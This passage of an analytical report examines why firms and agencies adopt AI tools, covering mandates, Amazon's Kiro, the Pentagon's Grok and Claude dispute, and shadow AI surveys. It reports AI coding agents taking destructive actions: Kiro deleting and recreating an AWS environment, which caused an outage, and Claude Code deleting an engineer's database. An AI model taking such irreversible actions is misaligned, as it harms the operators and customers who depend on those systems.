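Companies under pressure to appear up to date can also exaggerate their use of AI. In March 2024 the US Securities and Exchange Commission announced that two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, would pay a total of $400,000 to settle charges that they had made false claims about their use of AI. Delphia had told clients that it used their data in AI-driven investing, but it did not have that capability. The firms neither admitted nor denied the charges.

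One possible motive is to please investors. Brandenburger and Polak (1996), in *When Managers Cover Their Posteriors*, showed in a theoretical model that managers who care about the current share price may make the choice investors favor, even when their own better information points the other way. If investors believe that every company should use AI, a skeptical manager has a reason to adopt it or pretend to. Pretending may be enough, since Wang found that companies linked to a fashionable technology in the press gained reputation even without investing in it.

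A company that only pretends to use AI avoids the harm of an unreliable tool but can mislead other companies. In the cascade example, the third firm put the chance that the tool was good at 57% after seeing two firms adopt it. If those two firms had announced that they were using the tool but had never tested it, their announcements would be no evidence that it was good. The third firm should then rely on its own unfavorable test result, which leaves the chance at only 30%. If it believed the announcements, it would adopt the tool despite that result.

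### Telling the explanations apart

The explanations differ in whom a firm should copy and in what should make it stop.

| Reason for copying | Whom the firm copies | What should weaken the copying |
|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty about what to do | Organizations it regards as successful or legitimate | Clear goals and a way to measure results |
| Learning from others' choices | Firms that seem to have tested the tool | Credible public test results |
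| Fear of taking the blame alone | Firms whose managers employers use for comparison | Keeping the manager's choice private |
| Real cost of delay | Direct rivals | Evidence that latecomers lose nothing |

Comparing different kinds of organizations can help show why they copy each other's use of AI. A city's water department has no rivals that could take its customers, so if it rushes into AI as fast as private companies do, pre-empting rivals can't be the reason. An owner who runs a small firm alone has no employer to impress but can still learn from what others do. If such owners copy others as much as hired managers in similar firms do, career fears probably aren't the main cause.

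*The delegated portfolio management problem* (2009) models a market in which fund managers with good reputations pay for private information, while those with poor reputations herd. If the same is true of managers choosing AI, those with weak records should be the most likely to copy rivals' choices without running their own tests. Cascades don't predict this difference if both groups have equally good evidence.

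Public test results don't cleanly distinguish a cascade from reputational herding. They should break a cascade, but they could also weaken reputational herding, because a manager can't easily blame bad luck for a failure that the tests predicted. A version of the experiment described earlier, with employers watching instead of colleagues, could separate the two.

### How fear could lead to an unreliable tool

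Pressure to adopt AI doesn't by itself push a firm toward a bad tool, since a firm afraid of being last can still buy from the most dependable vendor. In the herding example, failing along with everyone else still hurts the manager somewhat, so if two tools are equally popular, the manager should prefer the more dependable one. One of Übellacker's interviewees worked for a heavily regulated tax and audit firm. Its employees used a version of ChatGPT adapted to its compliance rules, and the firm rejected many AI ideas because they failed a business or risk evaluation.

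Fear of appearing behind competitors leads a firm to choose an unreliable tool only if something else also goes wrong. The firm might choose in a hurry, skip testing, or prefer a famous name to a better product.

The strongest evidence is for haste. Half of the chief executives in IBM's 2025 survey said the pace of recent investment had left their organization with disconnected, piecemeal technology. IBM (2026) surveyed 2,000 senior technology executives between January and April 2026, and 70% said teams in their business were deploying technology faster than the IT department could track (*New IBM Study Finds CIOs & CTOs Face Growing AI Control Gap*, Athens CEO, 2026). Only 11% felt fully ready for the number of AI agents they expected within a year. An IT department that doesn't know about a tool can't compare it with a better one. The executives described fast, disorderly adoption, but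 they didn't say whether the tools their firms chose were less reliable than the alternatives.

There is less evidence that fear makes firms skip testing. In the 2026 survey, 77% of organizations reported that AI adoption was outpacing their governance (the rules and oversight for its use), but a firm with weak governance can still test a tool well before buying it. Pan and colleagues found that many teams had no fixed set of test tasks for their agents, but they didn't ask whether fear of competitors was the cause. Tests can also be hard to design for new kinds of work, and people find it easier to skip them when their colleagues do.

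Testing matters all the more because buyers don't always notice when they have chosen poorly. One of Übellacker's interviewees said that people who buy an AI application tend to be "extremely happy" even when it isn't performing. This is a single remark, but it suggests that a firm can't count on staff complaints to reveal a hurried mistake.

Of these steps, only a preference for famous names directly concerns which AI an organization chooses. In IBM's 2026 survey of chief executives, 39% said their organization relied mainly on pre-trained foundation models, which are large general-purpose models built by other companies. Only 13% expected this to be their main approach in 2030. The IBM Institute for Business Value argues that without clear direction, teams choose generic AI because it is easier, faster and needs no debate. It advises firms not to pick the largest model merely because it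 is available. This is IBM's interpretation, not a survey result, and IBM sells the customized systems it recommends.

The Princeton tests showed that a large, well-known model is not necessarily the less reliable choice. A firm that adopts the same leading model as its rivals may get a more dependable tool than it would have found alone. The greater danger is copying the model without the tests and human checks that made it dependable for the rival.

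## Executive mandates and the choice of tool

Leaders who fear falling behind competitors can issue an executive mandate, which is an order or target for staff to use AI. Some mandates let staff pick the tool. These affect whether staff use AI and how much they use it. Other mandates specify the tool, so they also determine which one staff use.

An example with invented numbers shows why the difference matters. An employee can do a routine job with a script (a short program that follows fixed rules), an outside AI tool or the company's own AI tool. The employee bears a fifth of each job's cost, in lost time and annoyance, and the firm bears the rest. Credit for using AI is worth $6 per job to the employee.

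| Way of doing the job | Total cost of time and errors | Employee's cost with no mandate | Employee's cost if any AI use earns credit | Employee's cost if only the company's tool earns credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Script | $20 | $4 | $4 | $4 |
| Outside AI tool | $30 | $6 | $0 | $6 |
| Company's AI tool | $45 | $9 | $3 | $3 |

With no mandate, the employee uses the script. If any AI use earns credit, the employee switches to the outside tool and the total cost rises to $30. If only the company's tool earns credit, the employee switches to that one and the cost rises to $45.

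A general order to use AI can therefore explain why staff skip a dependable non-AI alternative, such as the documentation that the Microsoft engineer ignored. But it gives them no reason to pick the worse of two AI tools, unless the order favors that tool.

An order to use one tool can also make work more reliable. Few departments could spare the 190 hours of checking per tool in the earlier invoice example, but a central team could check the tools once and require everyone to use the more reliable one. The order does harm if leaders skip the checking or choose a tool for reasons other than reliability.

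### When a firm measures usage but not quality

*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) examines an employer who wants several things from a worker but can measure only some of them. A factory that pays by the piece may get more pieces of lower quality. Critics of paying teachers by their students' test scores similarly argue that teachers will drill the tested skills and neglect curiosity and creative thinking. This multitask problem arises when a firm measures how much its staff use AI but not how good the results are.

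Suppose an employee has ten hours a week to write reports with AI. Each report takes one hour to produce and another to check. A report is worth $200 to the firm, but one unchecked report in four contains an error that costs $600. In ten hours the employee can produce five checked reports, worth $1,000, or ten unchecked ones, worth $2,000 minus $1,500 in error costs, or $500. If the firm pays a $10 bonus for each report written with AI, the employee earns $50 by checking and $100 by not checking, even though the unchecked reports are worth $500 less to the firm.

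In Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, how tiring the work is depends only on the total attention a worker gives to all tasks. In a simple version, the worker earns *a* for each hour of producing reports and *b* for each hour of checking them. An hour of either is equally tiring, so the worker spends every hour on whichever pays more. If the firm can't measure checking, *b* is zero, and even a tiny reward for output leads the worker to stop checking altogether.

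The firm could also reward checking, but a careful checker can still score badly by chance. Workers who dislike uncertain income need extra pay of ½rb²σ² to accept such a reward, where r is how strongly they dislike risk and σ² is the variance of the random error in the measure. A noisier measure makes checking more expensive to reward, so b should be lower. But a must then fall too, or the worker will stop checking.

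Holmstrom and Milgrom conclude that when one part of a job is hard to measure, the employer should weaken the rewards for the other parts. A fixed wage can be best, as long as workers still make a reasonable effort without a bonus. The employer can also give the hard-to-measure task to a different person, or use rules instead of rewards. For instance, a firm could have one employee produce reports and another check them, or forbid anyone to send a report that a colleague hasn't read.

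The model predicts that usage targets will reduce checking where nobody measures quality. It can also apply to the choice of tool, because an employee who gets credit for using an unreliable tool may leave its errors for someone else to find.

### What technology executives report

Executive mandates appear to be common. In IBM's 2026 survey of 2,000 technology executives, 80% reported AI transformation mandates driven by their chief executive. Only 11% felt fully ready for the agents they expected within a year, so at least 69% had a mandate without feeling fully ready. However, a "transformation mandate" is broader than an order that staff use AI, and could mean redesigning one department.

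Two thirds of the executives said they were accountable for AI systems they didn't fully control. This makes the multitask problem worse, because a chief executive who orders the use of AI agents can count how many the company has deployed, while the head of technology has to answer for their failures.

Those failures are frequent enough to matter. IBM Institute for Business Value's *Redefining the tech leader's mandate* (2026), the full report on the survey, gives an average of 54 agent incidents per organization in the previous year, defined as unintended or harmful events that a person had to correct. About nine of them took more than four hours to contain. The organizations expected to average 1,661 agents each by 2027, up 38%. That implies about 1,200 at the time of the survey, or one detected incident a year for every 22 agents.

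Organizations that built controls into their AI systems had 25% fewer incidents. However, IBM sells such systems, and the report states that its associations don't prove cause. The report also doesn't compare organizations with and without mandates, so it can't show that the mandates caused the incidents.

Most of this evidence concerns whether and how much organizations use AI, rather than which tools they choose. However, 71% of the executives cited the availability of better models as a main reason for retiring or replacing a model. Many large organizations evidently switch when something better appears, although "better" may mean more capable rather than more reliable.

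### AI use in performance reviews

A mandate has more force when it affects careers. Tobias Lütke, chief executive of Shopify, told employees in an April 2025 memo that using AI was now a baseline expectation and that the company would add questions about it to performance reviews. *Amazon warns against tokenmaxxing* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that in September 2026 he complained that some workers were producing "slop grenades", meaning AI-written emails and code that make more work for the colleagues who review them. The multitask model predicts this pattern, but one executive's complaint doesn't show how common it is.

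Amazon revised its guidelines for software engineers in October 2026. Terkowitz (2026), in *An update from Amazon engineering leadership on the role of the developer*, explains that the company prefers to judge engineers by long-term results. But results can take years to appear and are hard to trace to one cause, so some teams had instead measured token use, adoption of AI tools or the number of code changes. Terkowitz calls these measures deeply flawed and warns that they could do harm as targets, but considers it appropriate for staff to use them carefully when thinking about their careers and their organization's performance.

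Terkowitz's reason is that the measures correlate well with results that matter. That argument is open to the objections raised earlier against token leaderboards, but he partly answers them. Osmonbekov reports that Terkowitz wants managers to check whether their heaviest AI users' output has risen to match their use.

The memo also tells engineers whose work doesn't benefit from current AI tools to document why and tell their manager. Terkowitz calls this "a finding, not a failing". If managers follow the advice, an engineer who knows that a script is more dependable than an agent can say so without seeming slow to adopt AI. The Microsoft engineer who feared scoring too low had no such assurance.

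Whether mandates lower the quality of work is harder to establish. David Loker of CodeRabbit, a code review company, says in *An AI agent destroyed this coder’s entire database* (Nolan, 2026) that firms can easily measure how much more code they produce but not what happens to it afterward. CodeRabbit examined 470 proposed changes to publicly available software and found about 1.7 times as many issues in AI-written code as in human-written code. In a 2025 survey by the cloud company Fastly, nearly 30% of senior engineers said that fixing AI output took up most of the time AI had saved them.

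These figures come from companies with products to sell, and they describe older models. They also compare AI with human work rather than compulsory AI use with voluntary use. An engineer may get good results when free to choose AI for suitable jobs but poor ones when required to use it for everything. To measure the effect of a mandate, a company would have to impose it on randomly chosen teams and compare their errors with other teams' errors several months later.

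### Amazon and Kiro

Before Amazon revised its guidelines, it had pushed both AI in general and Kiro, its own AI coding tool, in particular. It released Kiro in July 2025. In October, after an assessment of about six months, it told its engineers not to use Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. In November two senior vice presidents, Peter DeSantis and Dave Treadwell, signed an internal memo recommending Kiro, according to Reuters' *Amazon pushes in-house AI coding tool Kiro over competitors’, memo shows*. Amazon would continue to support the outside tools that staff already used, but it did not plan to add others.

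Amazon also sells Kiro and used the memo to ask engineers for feedback to improve it. A company that can improve a product it sells by learning from its own staff can reasonably have them use it, even when another tool would do the job somewhat better. In the example at the start of this section, the company's tool cost $15 more per job than the outside one. Using it would still benefit the company if what it learned was worth more than $15 per job.

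The general mandate was the weekly AI-use target described earlier, which Amazon set for 80% of its developers.

#### The December outage

In mid-December 2025 Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud-computing business, had a 13-hour interruption to a system that customers use to look up their costs. Four people familiar with the matter told the Financial Times that engineers had let Kiro, an Amazon AI tool, make changes, and that it chose to "delete and recreate the environment" the system ran in. Employees said that another Amazon AI tool had been involved in an earlier disruption. In both cases the engineers had not required a second person's approval, as they normally would.

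Amazon called both incidents "user error, not AI error". It said that Kiro asks for authorization by default, and it blamed the December incident on access control because the engineer had broader permissions than expected. It also said that any developer tool or manual action could have caused the same problem, and that it had no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools. The December incident affected one service in parts of mainland China. Afterward, Amazon introduced safeguards including mandatory peer review and staff training.

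Amazon's explanation and the employees' account are compatible, because how well an agent's failures are contained depends on both its own decisions and the permissions people give it. The dependable alternative in December was Kiro with a second engineer approving its changes. That option was available, would have given someone a chance to stop the deletion, and was already normal practice, so this narrow choice appears to meet the three conditions for a true case.

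The choice was about how to supervise a tool, not which tool to buy. There is also no direct evidence that the mandate led to that choice. An engineer could have met the weekly target with a single, carefully reviewed use of AI.

Amazon's account of a later series of outages also met with doubt. Nolan reports that internal documents for a March 2026 meeting listed AI-assisted changes as a factor in a "trend of incidents", and that someone deleted the reference before the meeting. Amazon said that only one of the incidents involved AI and that AI did not cause it.

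#### The demand for Claude Code

By February 2026, about 1,500 Amazon employees had endorsed a call on an internal forum for the company to adopt Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool. According to Slashdot's *Amazon Engineers Want Claude Code* (2026), some of them found it awkward to sell Claude Code to customers through Amazon's cloud service when they couldn't use it for their own production work. Amazon replied that it had no explicit ban but set stricter requirements for production use. TechRepublic's *Amazon Engineers Revolt Over AI Tool Restrictions* describes a formal approval process that teams had to go through first.

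In May 2026 Amazon made Claude Code available to its engineers and announced that Codex would follow a week later. Both run on Amazon's own cloud service. Amazon said that its teams still primarily used Kiro and that 83% of its engineers used it, Tangermann reports in *Amazon Pushed Its Employees to Use Its In-House AI Coding Tool*.

Kiro itself runs on Anthropic's Claude models, so the dispute was about the product built around the model. That product can still affect reliability, because it determines which files the model receives, when it needs permission to act and whether it tests its work before finishing.

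The 1,500 endorsements don't measure reliability. The engineers may have wanted Claude Code because it was faster, had more features or was already familiar from home. The 83% figure doesn't measure reliability either, since people may use a tool only because their employer recommends it. Single accidents also don't show which product is more reliable. Nolan's article describes how Claude Code deleted the database of Alexey Grigorev, an engineer outside Amazon, after he let it make changes without the usual checks. That failure closely resembles the one in December.

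The Amazon case therefore fails the second condition for a true case when treated as a choice between Kiro and Claude Code, since nobody has shown that Claude Code was more dependable. It meets the availability condition for Amazon, which could have allowed Claude Code for production work at any time, as it did in May, but not for individual engineers, who couldn't freely use it for that work. Amazon could also have compared the two tools on its own code, which would satisfy the condition that the buyer could have known.

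The case is better evidence of how mandates affect the choice of tools in general. Two executives narrowed the choice for thousands of engineers, whose main way to object was to complain. The complaints seem to have worked, since the company gave way about six months after the memo.

### The Pentagon, Grok and Claude

Until February 2026, Claude was the only AI model on the systems that hold the US Department of Defense's most sensitive work, according to Axios' *Musk's xAI and Pentagon reach deal to use Grok in classified systems*. That month the department agreed to let Elon Musk's company xAI put its Grok model on those systems too.

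#### The warnings about Grok

Officials had raised concerns about Grok for more than a year. The Wall Street Journal's *Government Agencies Raise Alarm About Use of Elon Musk’s Grok Chatbot* (2026) describes a classified National Security Agency review in November 2024 that found security problems with Grok that it did not find with other models, including Claude. A team at the General Services Administration, which handles purchasing for the federal government, reported that Grok tended to comply with unsafe requests when it ran without added safeguards. People who reviewed Grok for the government said it was more vulnerable than other models to data poisoning, in which false or manipulated data corrupts the information a model relies on.

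Some of the warnings came from inside the Pentagon, where the responsible-AI team sent memos about Grok's safety up the chain of command. The team's head, Matthew Johnson, left in February 2026, partly because he believed safety had become an afterthought, people familiar with the matter told The Wall Street Journal. The General Services Administration responded that it had reviewed Grok under its established procedures and would keep it on schedule. A Pentagon spokesman said the department was excited to have xAI on board.

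#### The Pentagon's reasons

The Pentagon's main reason was control over how it could use the technology. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that the department's AI contracts permit "any lawful use". xAI agreed. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare. Michigan Public's *Pentagon is embracing Musk's Grok AI chatbot as it draws global outcry* (2026) reported that Hegseth also wanted more models in service and promised to put the world's leading ones on every classified and unclassified network. US officials had also found Grok useful in war games because it imitated adversaries well.

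Anthropic's refusal was partly about reliability. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) records the company's belief that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably, given how grave a mistake could be. Microsoft similarly advises against using its COPILOT function for financial reporting. In both cases, the seller warns the buyer against using the product for a particular task. If the warning is right, the dependable alternative for that task is a person. xAI's acceptance of the contract terms shows what the Pentagon may do with Grok, but it doesn't show that Grok can do those things reliably.

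#### The designation and the lawsuits

Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on February 24. According to the same court order, he praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" but said the Pentagon had many other vendors and none would hold a veto over it. He gave Anthropic three days to accept the "all lawful uses" terms. Anthropic refused, and on February 27 President Trump told all federal agencies to stop using its products. The Pentagon then designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label that lets it exclude a supplier on national security grounds. On March 6 the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

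The Pentagon had made the designation under two laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts. On August 27 the California court ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism, and that the designation under one of the laws was arbitrary. The judge noted that the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. She also wrote that the Pentagon was free to choose any AI vendor it liked.

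On September 25 the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., upheld the designation under the other law by two votes to one. The majority found "ample support" for the Pentagon's conclusion that continuing to build Claude into its systems posed a national security risk. On October 13 Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The request was still pending on November 20, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before* that the full court would probably take the case.

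Neither court compared the reliability of Claude and Grok. At a hearing in May, two of the appeals judges suggested that AI's unpredictability helped justify treating Claude as a risk, as Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reported. That argument can't explain a preference for Grok, because Grok is a language model and can be unpredictable too.

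#### Testing the choice against the three conditions

Two Pentagon decisions affect the test differently. Approving Grok gave staff another option without requiring anyone to stop using Claude, while excluding Claude took an option away. Even after Claude was excluded, staff did not have to use Grok for everything. In late August the Pentagon added ChatGPT and Grok to its platform for unclassified work, which already offered Google's Gemini, according to NOTUS's *Pentagon Broadens AI Tools to Include ChatGPT and Grok*. In May the Pentagon had announced plans to put advanced commercial models on classified networks.

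Claude was available for most of the Pentagon's work, since staff had used it for classified tasks before the dispute. Anthropic's terms prohibited two uses. After March, staff couldn't use Claude because of the Pentagon's own order, so its unavailability doesn't show that the Pentagon had no choice.

It is less certain whether Claude was more dependable. Analysts told The Wall Street Journal that military users had relied on it partly because many in the industry saw it as more reliable. One of them, Gregory Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a think tank, did not think Claude and Grok performed equally well across the capabilities the Pentagon needs. But Hegseth had praised Claude's capability, not its reliability. Most of the warnings about Grok came from unnamed officials and concerned security and safeguards, not how often it completes military tasks correctly.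 The National Security Agency's review was also more than a year old by the time of the deal, and xAI had released newer versions of Grok since.

The Pentagon meets the condition that the buyer could have known, since its own specialists had put their concerns in writing. Ignorance is therefore a poor explanation for its choice.

The Pentagon case therefore comes closer than Amazon's to a choice of the less reliable tool, but the choice may still have been reasonable by the Pentagon's own standards. A military might accept more errors from a model if its seller places fewer limits on how commanders can use it. That preference about contract terms, like a lower price, has to be weighed against the harm the errors cause. The California court found that Anthropic had no access to its models once they were running on national security systems, which makes it less likely that the company could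 have switched Claude off in a crisis, though the bans themselves would still have applied.

Weighing the terms against the errors requires estimating how often each model fails at the work in question. In a March 15 letter to Hegseth, Senator Elizabeth Warren asked whether the Pentagon had put Grok through the testing it normally requires for purchases, and what the tests had involved (Warren, 2026). The results of any such tests would be the best evidence of whether Hegseth knowingly accepted a less reliable model. If the Pentagon did not do this testing, he gave up Claude without knowing how much reliability the Pentagon would lose.

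## Employees who choose their own AI tools

The Amazon engineers who wanted Claude Code asked their company for it. Many employees elsewhere use the AI tool they prefer, whether or not their employer has approved it. Almost nobody has measured whether the tools these employees pick are less reliable than the ones they pass over.

### What counts as shadow AI

Shadow AI means AI tools that employees use for work without their employer's approval. If an accounting firm has approved only Microsoft Copilot, an accountant there who pastes a client's figures into a personal ChatGPT account is using shadow AI. If she sends the client a Copilot summary that she hasn't read, she is using an approved tool carelessly, and a different tool wouldn't solve that problem.

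Personal accounts that managers tolerate are harder to classify. In August 2025 the cybersecurity news site Cybernews surveyed American employees, and 59% said they used AI tools their employer had not approved. Journal of Accountancy's *Lurking in the shadows* reports that 57% of these users said their direct manager knew about and supported this use. Another 16% said their manager didn't care, according to *Shadow AI is the silent data risk taking over workplaces*. The remaining 27% of users, or about 16% of all employees surveyed, did not report a supportive or indifferent manager.

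Only 10% of the employees said their company strictly prohibited shadow AI, and 23% said the company had no official policy on it. In a company without a policy, an unapproved tool may be one that nobody there has considered.

Employees can also use an unapproved version of an approved product. BlackFog (2026), a security company, found that 34% of employees used free versions of company-approved AI tools. Free versions often lack the company version's data protections and may run on a smaller model. OpenAI's models differed widely in *Humanity's First Exam*, so two people who both use ChatGPT may be using models that differ greatly in reliability.

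### Why the surveys disagree

Published figures range from 27%, in 1Password's *The Access-Trust Gap* (2025), to 88%, in a Gartner survey (2026). The table compares them with figures from the Cybernews and BlackFog surveys, TrustedTech's *Bosses Using Banned AI Are the Biggest Threat to Workplace Data Security*, and Microsoft's *Rise in ‘Shadow AI’ tools raising security concerns for UK organisations*. The Cybernews sample size comes from MarketingProfs.

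| Survey | Date and sample | What it counted | Result | Sponsor's business |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybernews | August 2025; 1,003 employed US adults | People who use AI tools their employer hasn't approved | 59%; 93% of executives and senior managers | Cybersecurity news |
| TrustedTech | March 2026; 2,001 UK and US employees | People who use unapproved AI tools at work | 65% of senior decision-makers; 31% of staff below them | Microsoft licenses and AI consulting |
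| Gartner | Early 2026; 12,004 employees and managers in 40 countries | People with company AI who also use personal AI tools for business tasks | 88% | Research and advice for executives |
| BlackFog | November 2025; 2,000 UK and US employees of companies with over 500 staff | People who use AI tools their employer hasn't sanctioned | 49% | Security products against data theft |
| 1Password | 2025; 5,200 desk workers in six countries | People who have used AI applications their company did not buy or approve | 27% | Password and access security |
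| Microsoft | October 2025; 2,003 UK employees | People who have ever used unapproved consumer AI tools at work | 71%; 51% do so weekly | Copilot and other workplace software |

Much of the range in survey results comes from whom the surveys included and what they asked. Gartner left out people without company AI and counted any personal tool, even one the employer allows. In Microsoft's survey, 71% said they had used an unapproved tool at some point, and 51% said they did so every week.

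Such figures can differ widely even for the same firm. A hypothetical firm with 100 employees has given 50 of them an AI tool. Forty of those 50 use personal accounts for some of their work, as do 20 of the other 50. The firm has allowed half of these 60 people to do so. Gartner's question would give 80% (40 of the 50 with the tool). Asking all staff about personal accounts would give 60%, and asking them only about unapproved use would give 30%.

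The samples differ too. TrustedTech reports that 48% of employees overall use unapproved tools, but about half of its sample were senior decision-makers, whose rate was 65%, compared with 31% for other employees. If senior decision-makers were a fifth of the workforce, the same rates would give 38%. In 1Password's sample, 37% of respondents worked in IT or security. They may follow the rules more closely than others or feel freer to ignore them, so it isn't clear whether they raised or lowered the result.

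All these surveys also depend on people knowing what their employer has approved. In the University of Melbourne and KPMG survey described earlier, 56% of employees who used AI said they had used it at work without knowing whether it was allowed.

1Password and BlackFog sell security products, while Microsoft and TrustedTech profit when companies buy an approved alternative, so all four have a commercial reason to make shadow AI look alarming. The sponsors' interests don't explain the range of figures, since the lowest comes from a security company and the highest from a company that mainly sells advice. But they may explain why the sponsors report a great deal about leaked data and almost nothing about wrong answers.

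Netskope, another security company, analyzes internet traffic instead of asking people, so its data don't depend on memory or honesty. It found that the share of AI users who used personal AI apps fell from 78% to 47% in a year. TechCentral.ie's *Risky shadow AI use remains widespread* (2026) gives the period as October 2024 to October 2025. The data cover only organizations that use Netskope's products and can't show whether a manager had approved the use of a personal account.

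### The NANDA study

The best-known study of personal AI use at work is *The GenAI Divide* (Challapally, Pease and colleagues, 2025), from Project NANDA, an MIT project that develops infrastructure for AI agents. Between January and June 2025, the team reviewed more than 300 publicly disclosed AI projects, interviewed representatives of 52 organizations and surveyed 153 senior leaders at four industry conferences.

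In one study, only 40% of companies had bought an official subscription to a language model, while workers at more than 90% of companies regularly used personal AI tools for work. The 90% is a share of companies, though VentureBeat reported it as a share of employees and a chart in the study labels it that way too.

The difference matters because a company counts as having personal use if even one worker there uses personal tools. If 54% of all workers used them and researchers asked three workers chosen at random at each company, they would find at least one user at about 90% of companies. If they asked ten at each, they would get the same result with only 21% of workers using personal tools. Elsewhere, Challapally and colleagues put personal use among knowledge workers at "over 40%". They also write that almost everyone in their study used a language model in some form, but people who agree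 to discuss their company's AI projects probably use AI more than most.

#### The 95% failure figure

Many headlines about the study said that 95% of companies' AI pilots fail. Futuriom's *Why We Don't Believe MIT NANDA's Weird AI Study* (2025) objected that the report never explains where this number comes from. The most likely source is a chart about AI tools built for a particular company or task. In it, 60% of organizations had investigated such a tool, 20% had piloted one and 5% had successfully implemented one.

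On that chart, the 5% is a share of all organizations, including the 40% that never looked into such a tool. Among organizations that ran a pilot, the failure rate was 75%. The chart also shows that 50% of organizations had piloted general chatbots and 40% had implemented them, a failure rate of 20%.

A specialized tool counted as a success only if users or executives judged that it had a marked and lasting effect on productivity or profit. BigDATAwire points out that pilots with smaller benefits therefore counted as failures. Challapally and colleagues concede that their six-month observation period may have been too short for complex systems. The figures are also weak evidence about reliability, since a tool can work dependably without noticeably affecting a company's profits.

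Challapally and colleagues blame most of the failures on tools that don't remember feedback or adapt to how a company works. They may be right, but they also recommend agents with memory and name NANDA's own technology as part of the solution, so the project has a stake in that diagnosis.

#### Budgets for visible work

The researchers also asked executives to divide a hypothetical $100 of AI spending among their departments. Sales and marketing received most of it, though the report gives the share as about 50% in some places and 70% in another. Challapally and colleagues think this is because sales results are easy to count and show to a board. A sales team can report how many product demonstrations it gave or how quickly it answered emails. A procurement executive at a drug company said it was hard to justify a tool to the chief executive if it wouldn't directly raise revenue or cut measurable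 costs.

Yet some of the largest savings in the study came from less visible work. Companies saved $2 million to $10 million a year by ending contracts with outside firms for customer service and document processing. The way executives divided their budgets resembles the multitask problem, with money instead of effort going to whatever is easiest to measure. However, the budgets were hypothetical, and the executives were deciding where to use AI rather than which tool to buy.

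In the interviews, executives said they wanted a vendor they trusted above all, and Challapally and colleagues conclude that referrals and existing relationships predicted purchases better than a product's features did. A referral may pass on another company's real experience with a tool, or it may start a cascade in which many firms rely on one or two tests.

#### The lawyer and the $50,000 tool

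One interviewee, a corporate lawyer, kept using ChatGPT for drafting after her firm spent $50,000 on a specialized contract analysis tool. She found the tool's summaries rigid and thought ChatGPT produced better results, even though the vendor claimed to use the same underlying technology. Challapally and colleagues contrast the tool's price with a $20 monthly subscription.

The contrast is less striking than it looks. At $20 a month, $50,000 would buy about 208 subscriptions for a year, and the study doesn't report how many people the firm's tool served. Also, the firm had bought its tool to analyze contracts, whereas the lawyer used ChatGPT to draft text.

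The lawyer could revise each draft until it suited her, but she didn't trust ChatGPT with high-stakes contracts, because it repeated its errors and didn't retain clients' preferences. Other users in the study made a similar distinction, with 70% preferring AI to a junior colleague for quick tasks such as emails and 90% preferring a person for complex projects. The lawyer's choice of when to use ChatGPT seems sensible, though nobody tested whether its drafts were better.

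### Accepting more risk or finding a better tool

Employees who use shadow AI may be giving up reliability and data protection to save time. In BlackFog's survey, 60% agreed that unsanctioned tools were worth the security risks if they helped people work faster or meet deadlines. The employee gets most of the benefit, while the employer bears most of the risk. As an invented example, suppose that using a personal account saves $10 of working time on a job but adds a 1-in-20,000 chance of a leak that would cost the firm $500,000. The added risk costs the firm an average of $25 per job, for a net loss of $15, but an employee with a deadline notices only the time saved.

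According to an IBM finding cited in Journal of Accountancy, data breaches involving unapproved ("shadow") AI cost $670,000 more on average than those involving approved AI. That figure doesn't measure how likely a breach is.

A leak is also a different problem from a wrong answer, since a personal chatbot can add up a client's figures correctly and still expose them. BlackFog's results are good evidence that many employees would accept a security risk to save time, but not that anyone accepted more errors.

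Employees may instead be leaving a poor approved tool for a better one. About half of the employees in the Cybernews survey said their employer provided approved AI tools, but only 33% said those tools fully met their needs. In TrustedTech's survey, 28% of decision-makers cited greater efficiency as a reason for using unapproved tools. Gartner found that people who used both personal and company AI were 1.7 times as likely to report saving significant time as those who used only company AI. However, keen users may save more time whatever tools they have, and time saved does not measure accuracy.

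Gartner's announcement doesn't report whether employees trusted one kind of tool more than another, though Dynamic Business' *Turns out employees do not trust the AI tools their companies picked* treats Gartner's 88% as a sign of distrust. In a survey of 6,000 employees of large organizations by the computer maker Lenovo, 23% did not believe their employer's AI tools always produced reliable information, according to HCAMag's *Shadow AI rises as employees outpace workplace controls*. HCAMag gives no matching figure for personal tools, so the result can't show which kind employees thought was more reliable.

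Many employees who choose their own AI tools have no approved one to use instead. In Microsoft's survey, 28% gave this as a reason for using shadow AI, and 22% of the AI users in Lenovo's survey said their employer provided no AI tools. These employees are choosing whether to use AI at all, because their alternative is to do the work by hand or with ordinary software.

If employees use shadow AI because approved tools are missing or inferior, its use should fall when employers provide good ones. Netskope's European data fit this prediction. According to Help Net Security's *European AI adoption hits 99% with regulated data driving most policy violations*, the share of users with company-managed AI rose from 28% to 72% in a year, while the share using personal accounts fell from 79% to 43%. Companies may have blocked personal accounts at the same time, which would also have reduced their use.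 The two later shares add up to 115%, so at least 15% of users had both kinds of account. Those people had an approved tool, so they must have had some other reason to keep using personal accounts.

A company could test whether employees are choosing less reliable tools by running a sample of their real tasks several times through both the approved tool and the personal one, then having specialists score the results without knowing which tool produced them. None of the surveys did anything like this. The closest test so far is the Vals AI comparison of legal research tools described earlier, in which ChatGPT was as accurate as the specialist products on average but had worse sources.

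### What the reported motives suggest about status

Employees give mostly practical reasons for choosing their own AI tools. In Microsoft's survey, 41% said they used consumer AI tools at work because they were used to them in their personal lives. Familiarity saves learning time, but it doesn't indicate how often a tool makes mistakes. Decision-makers in TrustedTech's survey most often cited limited access to approved tools (29%), followed by the greater efficiency of unapproved ones.

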